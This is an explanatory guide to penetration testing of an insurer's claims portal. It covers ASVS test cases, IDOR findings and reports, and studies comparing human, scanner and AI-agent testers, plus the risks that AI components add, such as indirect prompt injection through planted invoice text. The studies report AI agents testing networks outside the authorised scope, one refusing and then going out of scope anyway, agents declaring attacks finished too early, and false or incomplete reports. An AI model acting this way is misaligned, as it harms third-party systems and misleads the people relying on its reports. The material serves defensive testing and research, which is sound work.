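In systematic testing, testers write each test case from a requirement, listing the steps and the expected result before anyone runs it. One common source of requirements is OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). OWASP released the latest stable version, 5.0.0, on 30 May 2025. It has 17 chapters and assigns each requirement a level from 1 to 3.

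Under Requirement 8.2.2 (Level 1), an application must allow access to specific data only to users with explicit permission for it. For the portal, this could become the following test case.

| Part of the test case | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | v5.0.0-8.2.2 |
| Set-up | A copy of the portal with two invented customers: A owns claim 1042 and B owns claim 1043 |
| Steps | Log in as A and open claim 1042. Repeat the request with 1043 as the claim number. |
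| Expected result | The portal refuses and reveals nothing from claim 1043 |
| Actual result | Left blank until the test |

The reference includes the version because OWASP may renumber requirements in a later one.

The expected result depends on the insurer's rules, which the insurer has to put in writing to meet requirement 8.1.1. The portal's permissions table specifies that customers can read their own claims, but not whether a couple with a joint policy can read each other's. The tester has to ask the insurer, because the same response from the portal could be a serious flaw or what the insurer intended.

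Elder and colleagues applied an earlier version of the standard to OpenMRS. They set aside 44 requirements that did not apply, such as one about mail servers, and used 131 test cases to cover 63 of the remaining 87, leaving 24 uncovered. Two people ran each case independently, and a third ran it if their results differed. A client should receive a similar list of uncovered requirements, because a lack of findings for those requirements is not evidence that the application meets them.

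Testers cannot check some requirements from outside. Prutchi analysed all 278 requirements in version 4 for the testing firm Bishop Fox and found that testers could verify almost all of Level 1 by penetration testing. Verifying the higher levels also required documents and access to infrastructure, such as logging systems and server settings. According to Yardeni, the working group rebalanced the levels in version 5, partly because it recognised that penetration tests should cover code too.

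The ASVS lists the security requirements an application should meet, and the Web Security Testing Guide explains how to test it. The current draft, OWASP's *WSTG*, has twelve groups of tests, including authentication, sessions, input validation and business logic. The last stable release is 4.2, and OWASP is working on 5.0. Test WSTG-ATHZ-04 checks whether users can reach records they shouldn't by changing the record number in a request. An older edition, OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)*, recommends using at least two users who own different records, so the tester doesn't have to guess what other records exist.

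OWASP's Top Ten is better known than either document but much less useful as a test plan. It lists ten broad subjects, so a buyer who orders a "Top Ten test" has not specified which tests to run. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), an article from a security firm, describes the list as an awareness document. The latest edition, the eighth, came out in November 2025 and still ranks broken access control first. According to CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, 3.73% of the tested applications had this problem.

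### Exploratory testing

Exploratory testers work without a script and choose each test based on the results of the previous one. They find attacks like the one that chains the cover checker and the password reset, because a tester who has just seen an account reference on one page will try it on another page that asks for one. Separate test cases for the two pages could have found both flaws without anyone noticing that an attacker could combine them.

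When testers work without a script, it is harder to show afterwards what they covered. In the study by Elder and colleagues, student testers recorded three-hour sessions on video and described vulnerabilities aloud as they found them. They then wrote a test case for each vulnerability so that someone else could reproduce it.

Systematic testing works better for rules that the insurer can state in advance and wants to check after every release. Exploratory testing is more useful for new features, unusual business rules and combinations of small faults. Most engagements need both. A tester can run the written permission tests first, which also teaches them how the portal behaves, and then explore whatever looked odd.

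### What the tester tries

Login tests cover every way into an account, including the password reset. The tester checks whether repeated wrong guesses lead to a delay or a lockout, and whether error messages reveal who has an account.

Session tests cover what happens after login. The tester can copy a session token, log out and send a request with the old token. The portal should refuse the request. In another test, an administrator removes a handler's role while the handler is logged in, and the tester checks whether the handler can still open claims.

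To test permissions, the tester works through the grid, checking whether a customer can access another customer's records or perform actions reserved for staff. CISA calls the first kind of flaw "horizontal" and the second "vertical". To look for vertical flaws, the tester sends requests meant only for staff directly from a customer's session.

In input tests, the tester looks for places where the application treats data as commands. The tester enters characters that have a special meaning in a database command or a web page and compares the response with the one for ordinary text. A difference suggests a flaw but doesn't prove one, because the portal may have rejected the characters. Some input takes effect only later. In stored cross-site scripting, for example, a script entered in a customer's description of an accident runs only when a handler opens the claim.

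Tests of business rules require the most knowledge of the client. A handler can release up to £1,000, so the tester might enter an £1,800 invoice as two payments of £900. The tester might also skip the approval page by sending the final request directly, or change the bank account after an approver has agreed the payment. Microsoft advises developers to make the server reject steps that are skipped, out of order or belong to another user. Each request may be valid on its own, so the tester has to know what the insurer meant the rule to prevent.

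When a test succeeds, the tester looks for the least harmful way to prove what an attacker could do. The tester can prove SQL injection on the administrators' report screen by making the database return its version number, without copying any customer records, and can demonstrate the password reset flaw on a test account. If a real customer's data appears by accident, the tester should stop, tell the insurer's contact and keep no more of it than the agreed rules allow.

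### The changed claim number

If the tester runs the test case for requirement 8.2.2 and customer A receives customer B's file, the application has an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). CISA describes these flaws as common and hard to prevent outside the development process, because each use is different and no simple library can supply the right check. It cites a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million financial files. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues identify the company as First American and explain that an attacker could get the records by changing a sequential number in a web address.

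A scanner may miss this flaw, as it would miss one in the lookup tool, because the server returns a well-formed claim page with status code 200 (success) and no error message. CISA says some scanning tools can detect these flaws but may need a specially configured environment and custom rules.

A person still has to check the results of a tool that tests a site with two accounts. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues built one that swapped record identifiers between two accounts on each of 100 sites, and it produced 584 kinds of request for them to examine. Of these, 254 involved public resources, such as images or articles. The status code was also unreliable. Of 77 kinds of request that the sites handled safely, eight still returned a success code, in some cases with a refusal in the text of the page. After manual checks, the researchers confirmed 19 vulnerabilities on seven of the sites.

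They tested these live sites without asking the operators, which would be a poor model for a commercial test, but their method of proof is good. Because they controlled both accounts, a successful test exposed only their own data. The portal's tester can add an unusual phrase to the description of B's accident and then do the same.

| Logged in as | Claim requested | Response | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
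| A | 1042 | A's file | A's account works normally |
| B | 1043 | B's file, with the phrase | What the owner should see |
| A | 1043 | B's file, with the phrase | A can read B's claim |
| Nobody | 1043 | Login page | The portal checks for a login but not for ownership |

The phrase shows that the portal did not just display A's own details under B's claim number, as some sites do. The tester then checks what else A can do with claim 1043. A can download B's medical report but cannot change B's address, so the finding concerns only confidentiality.

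The tester doesn't need to open other claims to estimate the scale. The portal numbers its claims in sequence, so a customer making one request a second could collect all 4,000 open claims in about 67 minutes.

### The report entry

Developers will use the entry to fix the flaw, and managers will use it to decide how urgent the fix is. The entry should have enough detail for someone who was not present to repeat the test.

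| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Any customer can read other customers' claims and documents |
| References | ASVS v5.0.0-8.2.2; WSTG-v42-ATHZ-04 |
| Location | Claim page and document download, with the version of the portal tested |
| Conditions | An ordinary customer account and a valid claim number; claim numbers are sequential |
| Steps and results | The four requests above, with the expected and actual response to each |
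| Evidence | Recorded requests and responses with times, and session tokens blacked out |
| Harm | Exposure of names, addresses, bank details and medical reports in up to 4,000 open claims |
| Severity | High: CVSS 4.0 base score of 7.1, with the value chosen for each metric |
| Cause | The code loads the claim by its number and does not check the owner |
| Repair | Check permission on the server whenever the program loads a claim or document |
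| Limits | The attempt to change an address failed; the tester did not try other changes, or the old mobile interface |

A title such as "IDOR in claims module" would be shorter, but a manager might not understand it. Without the last row, a developer could assume that the tester had checked every way of changing a claim.

### Repair and retest

The faulty code looks up claim 1043 by its number alone. For a customer's request, the repaired code could also require that the claim belong to the customer in the session. If A makes this request, the query returns nothing. Handlers and approvers need different rules, so the developers would do better to write one permission check and use it wherever the program loads a claim. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends denying access by default and checking permission on every request, so that a forgotten rule results in access being denied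 rather than granted.

The developers might prefer to replace the claim numbers with long random strings. CISA also recommends this because it makes valid identifiers hard to guess, but the permission check is still needed. In 13 of the 19 vulnerabilities that El Hajj Chehade and colleagues confirmed, the sites used the identifiers for private data in places that other users or the public could also reach, so an attacker could collect them without guessing.

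In the retest, the tester repeats the original four requests, then tries variations through the document download, the PDF export and the old mobile interface. The tester also confirms that A can still open claim 1042 and that handlers can open their assigned claims, since a repair that blocks staff may soon be undone.

Some repairs pass an obvious retest but still fail. Suppose the insurer now cancels each password reset code after five wrong guesses. The tester enters six wrong codes, one after another, and the portal refuses the sixth, but an attacker could send many guesses at once. Yardeni demonstrates this fault in a small login-code service, where 47 of 50 attempts got past a limit of five. The program read the count, compared it with the limit and then increased it, so it could check many attempts against the old count before increasing it for any of them.

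The first repair in Yardeni's demonstration stored the counts in a data structure designed for simultaneous use. The race detector, a tool that looks for unsafe sharing of data, then found nothing, and the test passed. But two attempts could still read the same count and both go ahead. The final version locks the whole operation, so each attempt must finish before the next can read the count. A tester who retests the insurer's password reset should therefore send guesses simultaneously as well as one at a time, and read the new code.

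## Human, automated and AI-assisted testing compared

A manual test is expensive because a skilled person directs it. Scanners have long done part of the work for less money. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the output and continue, now do much more of it. Several research teams have measured what a human tester adds by giving people and tools the same target.

### Four techniques on one application

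Elder and colleagues' study of OpenMRS is the most detailed comparison from before AI agents. It compared exploratory and systematic manual testing with two kinds of automated tool. Dynamic scanners send malformed requests to the running application and look for suspicious responses, while static tools search the source code for patterns that may indicate a flaw. The researchers used two tools of each kind, and 62 graduate students each spent three hours on exploratory testing. The researchers then merged duplicate findings so that each vulnerability in the final count needed its own repair.

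| Technique | Distinct vulnerabilities | More severe ones | Unique to the technique | Mean yield per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The static tools produced by far the longest list of findings, but 83% of them were less severe. For example, they flagged 233 functions for weak protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request. A dynamic scanner reported the application's lack of protection as a single low-severity problem.

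The techniques found mostly different flaws. Of the 823 flaws that the static tools found, only one also turned up by another technique, and it involved error pages that revealed details of the system. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, most of them cross-site scripting. Systematic testers found fewer flaws but a wider range, with at least one in each of the nine OWASP Top Ten categories that the study could cover, while the other techniques each found flaws in seven. Systematic testers also found 13 of the 17 flaws in login and identity checks, probably because the verification standard has many requirements on that subject and exploratory testers may find it dull.

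The hourly yields come from the students and overstate how productive exploratory testing was, because a flaw found by two students counted twice. Together, the 62 students found 185 distinct vulnerabilities in 186 hours, or about one an hour. The static tools probably yielded less for the students than they would for an analyst, since the assignment required teams to review as few as ten alerts per tool. The researchers reviewed the complete output themselves and estimated their own yield at 18 to 32 vulnerabilities an hour. If 17% of those were severe, as in the full list, that would be three to five severe flaws an hour, more than the exploratory testers found.

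An exploratory tester's finding is worth more than a static alert because it comes with a demonstration. Elder and colleagues counted an alert as a vulnerability if it could lead to a breach, even if nobody had found a way to exploit it. A manager who wants to know what an attacker could do now will learn more from the 165 severe exploratory findings than from the 142 static ones.

Elder's team repeated work that Austin and others had published in 2011 and 2013 on three smaller medical records systems, where the results were the opposite. On one system, OpenEMR, the dynamic scanner found 71 vulnerabilities an hour, the static tool 32 and exploratory testing 0.4. On another, a tester spent 15 hours on exploratory testing and found no vulnerabilities.

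Part of the difference may come from how the studies counted vulnerabilities. Austin's team seems to have counted every correct alert as one, whereas in the OpenMRS study the dynamic scanners produced an average of 34 correct alerts for each distinct vulnerability. Dividing 71 by 34 gives about two vulnerabilities an hour, which is close to the rate the OpenMRS students achieved with exploratory testing. Static tools had also improved, with 98% of their alerts correct on OpenMRS compared with at most 26% in the earlier studies. Claims that one technique is more efficient than another are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how vulnerabilities were counted and when the study was done.

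### Agents against professionals, and professionals with agents

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compares ten professionals with several AI agents on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each professional to work for at least ten hours, and scored every valid finding for its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

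The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among other copies of a model, up to eight at once in this study, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before the agent submits it. The better of two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Other agents did worse. Two refused the task, one stalled while exploring the network, and the rest mostly reported what a scanner would have found. The surrounding software mattered as much as the model: GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but only two of them when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex.

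People and agents missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page that needs a mouse and a screen. ARTEMIS, which worked only with text commands, reported some minor configuration faults on the same page and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their modern browsers rejected its outdated encryption and would not load the page.

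The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed. It found each flaw with at least one of the hints, but it found one, an SQL injection, only with the most detailed hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise where one was possible.

The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the better one $59, while an average American penetration tester earns roughly $60 an hour. The ARTEMIS figures exclude the cost of having a member of the research team watch each agent throughout, ready to stop it.

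Most testers will use an agent rather than compete with one. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with 40 participants, matched by experience into 20 pairs. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Each had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company network, in which only an outer zone was reachable from outside. The researchers also ran the same agent once without a person.

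| | With a model | Without a model | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean valid findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Median valid findings | 14 | 2 | |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Made a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The participant with the model found more in 18 of the 20 pairs. Assisted participants averaged 9.4 high or critical findings, compared with 4.1 for unaided participants, but an unaided tester got the highest score of all. The assisted group made 58 findings that the unaided group missed, and the unaided group made 16 that the assisted group missed, including ten high and one critical.

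Comparison with the agent that worked alone shows most clearly what a person added. The agent made 22 valid findings, more than the average assisted tester, but all were in the outer zone, and it spent its time on one content management system. A participant whose attack on the same system had stalled told the model to switch to a finance application, and the model got into the internal network from there.

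The model reported to two other participants that it had run out of promising attacks. One accepted this and stopped. The other doubted that the search was complete and told the model to search more widely, which led it to a way in without the participant needing to know one.

A single run is weak evidence of what agents can do alone. The researchers also chose this model partly because it rarely refused authorised testing, and a stronger model might have abandoned the content management system sooner. The evidence from comparing the two groups of people is much stronger, although it covers only one network and one model.

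### Newer results on web applications

Neither network study used a model as strong as today's best, and neither concentrated on web applications, where agents have also improved quickly. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three systems based on language models on 12 vulnerable web scenarios built for the study. PentestGPT, which suggests steps for a person to carry out, succeeded in 39% of attempts with a person and 31% when automated. The other two systems, both fully autonomous agents, succeeded in 3% and 6%. All three ran on models that are now well out of date.

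By June 2026, agents were finding real flaws that nobody had planted. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on known flaws in realistic web applications. The agents also reported some flaws that were not on the list, and manual checks confirmed that several were previously unknown and exploitable. In a separate network exercise, GPT-5.5 carried out a complex attack but did not take over the whole network.

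*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (October 2026) describes a larger search, in which agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof-of-concept exploit, in about 25 web applications. The researchers confirmed several critical ones but did not describe them because the vendors were still working on fixes.

Confirmed flaws in real software are better evidence than benchmark scores. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and found that most benchmarks record only success or failure, which cannot distinguish real ability from a good fit to the benchmark. They also warn that capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker looks for a hidden string, tend to overstate what an agent can do on a real system. In one study they cover, researchers detected 71 cases of memorised answers, and removing them lowered the success rate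 by 29%. Finding the string also confirms that the agent has succeeded, whereas a penetration tester has to decide without such a signal whether the evidence supports a finding.

### The work of checking

In the university study, 69 of the professionals' 71 submissions were valid (97%), compared with 27 of the agents' 41 (66%). ARTEMIS, for example, reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned a success code. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen immediately.

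Older tools could produce far worse rates of false reports. One of the dynamic scanners in the OpenMRS study raised 2,862 alerts, 91% of them false. But 2,484 of the false alerts came from a single rule for detecting ways to reach files outside the permitted folders. An analyst who has seen that the rule does not suit the application can reasonably switch it off. False reports from an AI agent are harder to clear in bulk because each comes with its own explanation and often its own demonstration.

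An AI agent's attack may work even when the vulnerability it reports isn't real. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, an AI triage step removed about half of the agents' reports, and people checked the rest. Many of those were still false, although the agents had run their attacks against working software. One agent reported that user A could access user B's data, which was true, but the application's rules gave both users access to the same data. An agent testing the claims portal could make the same mistake with a couple's joint policy.

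Assisted testers also produce more findings to check. Yu and colleagues had experts examine 411 candidate findings from the assisted group and 139 from the unaided group. The experts rejected 25.5% of the assisted group's candidates and, the published averages imply, about 19% of the unaided group's. This difference in quality is modest, but because the assisted group submitted more candidates, it had 105 rejected, compared with 27 for the unaided group. Some were rejected because they repeated another finding, not because they were false.

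If an expert needs half an hour to check each candidate, the output of one assisted tester in this study, about 21 candidates in eight hours, would take more than ten hours to check. An unaided tester produced seven candidates, which would take three and a half hours.

| | With a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Checking, at half an hour per candidate | 10.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
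| Valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Hours per valid finding | 1.2 | 2.0 |

AI-assisted testing still produces more findings per hour, but its advantage falls from 2.7 times as many to 1.7 times. If each check took two hours, the advantage would fall to about 1.2 times. A client who buys an AI-assisted test without asking who does the checking may have to do it themselves.

Some errors arise during report writing. One report in Yu's study described a suspected password-reset flaw as account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another participant submitted a report that named the wrong machine as the source of stolen credentials, which would have sent the client's staff to repair the wrong computer. Models also left out valid results from earlier in the day until participants told them to look again. When a participant told the model to state that the password-reset attack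 was incomplete, the submitted report included that statement.

### Variation between testers and between runs

The ten professionals at the university found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most of the testers found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. The two most productive testers found 13 each, so if the university had hired either one alone, it would have learned of about a quarter of the total. The least productive found three. All ten had security experience and each found at least one critical flaw, so a client could not easily have told from the reports which tester had missed the most.

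The size of the network explains some of this, because nobody can examine 8,000 machines closely in ten hours. Testers of a single portal would probably overlap more. The OpenMRS students, who all tested one application, submitted 484 reports, which the researchers reduced to 185 distinct vulnerabilities by removing duplicates and mistakes. In Yu's study, the unaided testers had a mean of 5.6 findings and a median of two, so a few very good testers produced much of the group's total.

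An agent's results also change from run to run. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same server, which had three weaknesses: a web shop vulnerable to SQL injection, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could access. A run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three.

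| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Few failures of any kind |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | The supplier's service was overloaded and cut runs short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Many runs used up their 25 steps |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | The model announced that it had finished too early |

Claude's result is weak evidence about the model, because the overloaded service caused all 39 of its failures. The failures of qwen are more worrying for a buyer of tests, because in 52 runs it marked the attack complete before exploiting everything, usually after one or two of the three services. The models were small or old even for 2026, but the software around them also made the task easier by listing the stages of the attack in advance and prompting a model to move on when it got stuck.

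Running an agent again is cheap and partly makes up for failed runs. If each GPT-4o-mini run had an independent 56% chance of full success, three runs would have a 91% chance of including at least one full success. For qwen, with a 25% chance per run, the figure would be 58%.

Repetition helps much less with a route that the model rarely considers. Of the 13 assisted testers in Yu's study who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same finance application. Two unaided testers got in through the network gateway, but no assisted tester did. Only one assisted tester's model tried the gateway, after the tester told it to, and the attempt failed. In Erdem's runs, GPT-4o-mini and qwen often took a password from the file server and tried it on the remote login (in 49 and 57 runs), while Claude and Gemini never did. The models had kept different amounts of their earlier conversation,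 so Erdem could not tell whether the model or its memory explained the difference. In either case, a hundred more runs with the same set-up might not have led Claude or Gemini to try the password.

A client who can afford two testers should therefore choose people who work differently. Two testers who use the same agent may be less independent than they look, so a client who relies on agents should use more than one model.

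### Actions outside the agreed scope

Testers who do more also have more chances to attack something without permission. In Yu's study, 15 of the 20 assisted testers acted outside the authorised scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 unaided testers. The assisted group made 505 such attempts and the unaided group made eight. Four people accounted for 87% of the assisted group's attempts, but excluding them and the unaided testers paired with them still leaves 11 of 16 assisted testers who went out of scope, compared with two of 16 unaided testers.

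Every assisted participant had told the model the scope at the start. In one case, a participant asked the model to check the connection to two authorised networks. The model found a third network, which was out of scope, and began testing that too. In another case, the model offered a list of next steps that included an out-of-scope network, and the participant picked it. The model later identified the network as outside the original authorisation but continued because the participant had approved it. In a third case, the model refused to go outside the scope but did so later in the same run.

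Lin and colleagues saw no scope violations by human testers or agents. But a researcher watched every agent session and could end it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. Few commercial clients would pay for that much supervision. The scope also covered 12 whole sections of the network, so an agent that followed a lead was more likely to stay in scope.

Having a person approve an agent's plans evidently isn't enough. Yu and colleagues recommend technical limits, such as a gateway that blocks traffic to any address outside the scope. The insurer could run the agent on a machine that can reach only the copy of the claims portal. This would protect the hosting company and the email service, but it would not enforce rules about what the agent does inside the portal. If the rules of engagement forbid sending money to an outside account, the copy should have no working connection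 to the bank.

### Whether to require a human tester

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, of whom 159 had used language models for it in the past year. 85% said people should stay involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Among them, the most common reasons were control of risk and scope (66%) and checking results (54%).

These survey responses are weak evidence that a human tester is necessary. Nearly all came from mainland China, 38% of respondents did not work in security, and many of the rest had a job at stake. The respondents' accounts of their daily work are more useful. Of those who used models, 87% said they still had to intervene to some extent. Among the 60 who usually gave the model a goal and let it plan the attack, 43% named departures from scope or safety limits as a main problem, compared with only one of the 18 who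 used it for help with small tasks.

A client has good reasons to require that a person take part in the test. Someone has to know what the insurer intended its rules to allow, and many of these rules are unwritten. A person can question an agent's report that it has finished, or move it from an unproductive target to a better one. Testers working without AI found serious flaws that AI-assisted testers did not. Someone also has to be accountable if the test damages a system or reaches one that belongs to another company.

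The evidence against a blanket requirement is also strong. Half of the unaided testers in Yu's study made about two valid findings or fewer in a full working day, so a contract that banned AI would probably buy a worse test. The 15 assisted testers who went out of scope would all have satisfied a contract that required only "human involvement". Paying people to repeat a test after every release costs too much, whereas an agent could work through the portal's grid of 360 requests and users every night. Some human advantages may not last. ARTEMIS missed the remote-control page because it could not use a graphical interface, but newer models can. An agent can also check against the insurer's access rules if the insurer writes them down.

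The arguments for using human testers because of their skill are therefore likely to weaken as models improve, while those based on authority and responsibility do not depend on how capable the model is. An insurer would do better to specify which decisions a person must make. A named tester could agree the expected result of each permission test with the insurer, reproduce every finding before it goes into the report, and approve any change to the scope in writing. An agent could do the repetitive tests and suggest others.

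The insurer could also ask the tester to spend the first day exploring without the agent. No study has tested that order of work, but it would let the tester form ideas about the portal before seeing the model's. The 16 findings that only unaided testers made suggest that the day would be useful.

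## Weaknesses that an AI component adds to an application

An application that contains a language model can still have decades-old types of weakness, such as broken permission checks and SQL injection. The model adds another weakness because it does not reliably separate its developer's instructions from the material it is working on. The resulting harm depends mostly on what the application lets the model read and do.

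### One stream of text

Software splits the text that the portal assembles for the model into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token, and every earlier token can influence the prediction, whether it came from the system prompt, the handler's question or the invoice. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel's view that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for the system prompt, the user's question and retrieved content.

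Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and suppliers train their models to give the system prompt priority. But the model learns this priority from examples and can fail to apply it to text unlike them. A database, by contrast, checks permissions with a fixed rule, so it refuses the same command every time if the account lacks permission.

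In an ordinary web request, the server can reject a claim number that contains anything but digits. The assistant can't restrict the text of an invoice this way, because it has to read whatever the garage wrote. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* points out that attackers exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions, which is also what makes the model useful.

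In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input, such as a customer telling the chat assistant to ignore its rules. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document, and they take effect only when someone else asks an ordinary question. The planted text may be invisible to people, for example white letters on a white page.

The indirect kind is more serious at the portal because a customer's own chat reaches only that customer's records, while a handler's assistant can look up policies and propose payments. A customer who plants text in an invoice therefore gains some of the handler's access. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reports that OWASP's 2026 list of AI risks describes the same pattern in support tickets, feedback forms and issue trackers. Almost anyone can write to these channels,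 and the assistants that read them often have staff-level access.

A jailbreak is an attack on the limits that a supplier trains into a model, such as its refusal to help make a weapon. The attacker is usually the user, who wants the forbidden answer. OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and an attacker may use both at once, but a tester has reason to distinguish them because training a model to refuse more harmful requests may not stop an injection that contains no harmful request. For example, if an attacker plants an invoice from a garage with the wrong account number, the assistant is still doing its job when it proposes the payment.

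### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. SQL injection has a dependable fix, so a developer who takes the comparison literally will expect one for prompt injection too.

| Premise | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The application joins trusted and untrusted text | A database command and words from a search box | A system prompt and an invoice |
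| The receiving software can't tell who wrote which part | True if the developer pastes the words into the command | True of any prompt |
| The attacker gains the use of someone else's access | The database account's | The assistant's tools' |
| The application can send instructions and data separately | Yes, with a parameterised query | Not to the model |
| A reviewer can confirm the repair by reading the code | Usually | No |

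In a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a placeholder where the search words will go. The database works out the command's structure first and receives the words separately, as a value, so they can't alter that structure. A customer who types part of a command into the search box learns only that no claim contains those words. Wherever a placeholder can be used, this works against anything the customer could type. A placeholder usually can't stand for a column name, so a developer who lets users choose how to sort a table has to check their choice against a list of allowed columns.

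A model has no such placeholder. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, another security firm, that every mitigation therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of AI risks, said that when the list began, developers seemed able to largely avoid prompt injection with enough care, as they can with SQL injection. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

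Untrusted text also serves a different purpose in a database than in a model. A search term should never act as a command, so a database can keep data and commands separate without losing any function. A letter about an insurance claim contains requests of the kind the insurer should act on, such as paying the garage directly or writing to a new address. Even a model that could correctly label every sentence as instruction or data would still have to judge which requests the sender was entitled to make.

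The UK's NCSC argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can undermine defences, because developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. It prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Programmers can normally correct this fault, but the NCSC thinks that in a model they can only make it less likely and less harmful. It therefore advises them to limit the model's actions with ordinary software, and not to use a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

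*Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection* (2026) keeps the comparison with SQL injection but gives similar advice. It finds current defences fragmented and often brittle, and recommends layering defences across the model, the software around it and the organisation.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions published CaMeL, a system design that addresses the problem the NCSC describes by separating instructions from data outside the model. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns values. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks where each value came from before passing it to a tool.

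For the handler's question, the program might look up the policy for this claim, compare it with the invoice and draft an email. Text in the invoice could not add a fourth step, but it could still supply a false account number or distort the summary. A request to "do what this letter asks" also can't be turned into a program until something has read the letter. CaMeL does not refute the NCSC's claim about models, but an application built this way is much less exposed to the weakness the NCSC describes than one that gives the model every tool and lets it choose among them.

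### Old flaws by a new route

Several familiar web flaws reappear when an attacker can reach the vulnerable part of an application through a model. The usual fixes still work if developers think to apply them.

A model's output can reintroduce cross-site scripting. The portal's developers know that a customer's description of an accident might contain a script, so they make the browser display it as plain text. They may not do the same for the assistant's summary, because it comes from the insurer's own system. If they don't, and the model copies a script from an invoice into the summary, the script runs in the handler's browser, within the handler's session.

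OWASP calls this improper output handling. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese practitioner's guide, explains that untrusted text needs treatment suited to the place where it will be used, such as a web page, a database command or an email. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Invicti, 2026), a security vendor's summary, the 2026 list adds the command-line terminal, where certain character sequences act as commands, and any program that automatically loads the links or images in a model's output.

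Search can reintroduce broken access control. Many assistants find relevant passages by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. The search picks passages by their closeness to the question, which doesn't depend on permissions, so it can return text the user isn't allowed to read.

Suppose the insurer put all 4,000 open claims into one index so that handlers could find similar repairs. A handler assigned 50 claims would then also be searching 3,950 that they have no right to read. A question about an unusual injury might bring up a stranger's medical report, even if the handler never changed a claim number. The search software has to exclude claims the handler may not read before it returns any results.

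Even then, the index may leak information. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, warns that when several customers share a system, an attacker may be able to infer what is in other customers' documents even when login checks work. Respan, a company that sells AI testing software, says attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from its embedding. An index of medical reports therefore needs the same protection as the reports.

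Tools can reintroduce server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Suppose the insurer adds a tool that opens links in invoices to check that a garage exists. A customer could submit an invoice with a link to an administration page on the insurer's internal network. The firewall would block the customer's own request for that page, but the tool's request would come from inside the network. The tool itself should block requests to internal addresses, including redirects from public ones, because an instruction in the system prompt is not enough.

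### More access than the task needs

Excessive agency means that an application lets its model do damage when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists OWASP's three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The flaw is in the application and doesn't depend on an attacker, because a model that misreads a legitimate invoice could do the same harm as a model that has been manipulated.

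The portal's lookup tool clearly has excessive permission, since it needs to read one customer's policy but can read 50,000. The assistant's ability to propose payments is harder to judge. It saves handlers time, and its autonomy seems modest because a member of staff must confirm each payment, but confirmation helps only if that person can recognise an error. A handler will notice if a £640 repair has become £6,400, but probably not if the garage's account number has changed. The payment screen should compare the number with the one on file and warn the handler if they differ.

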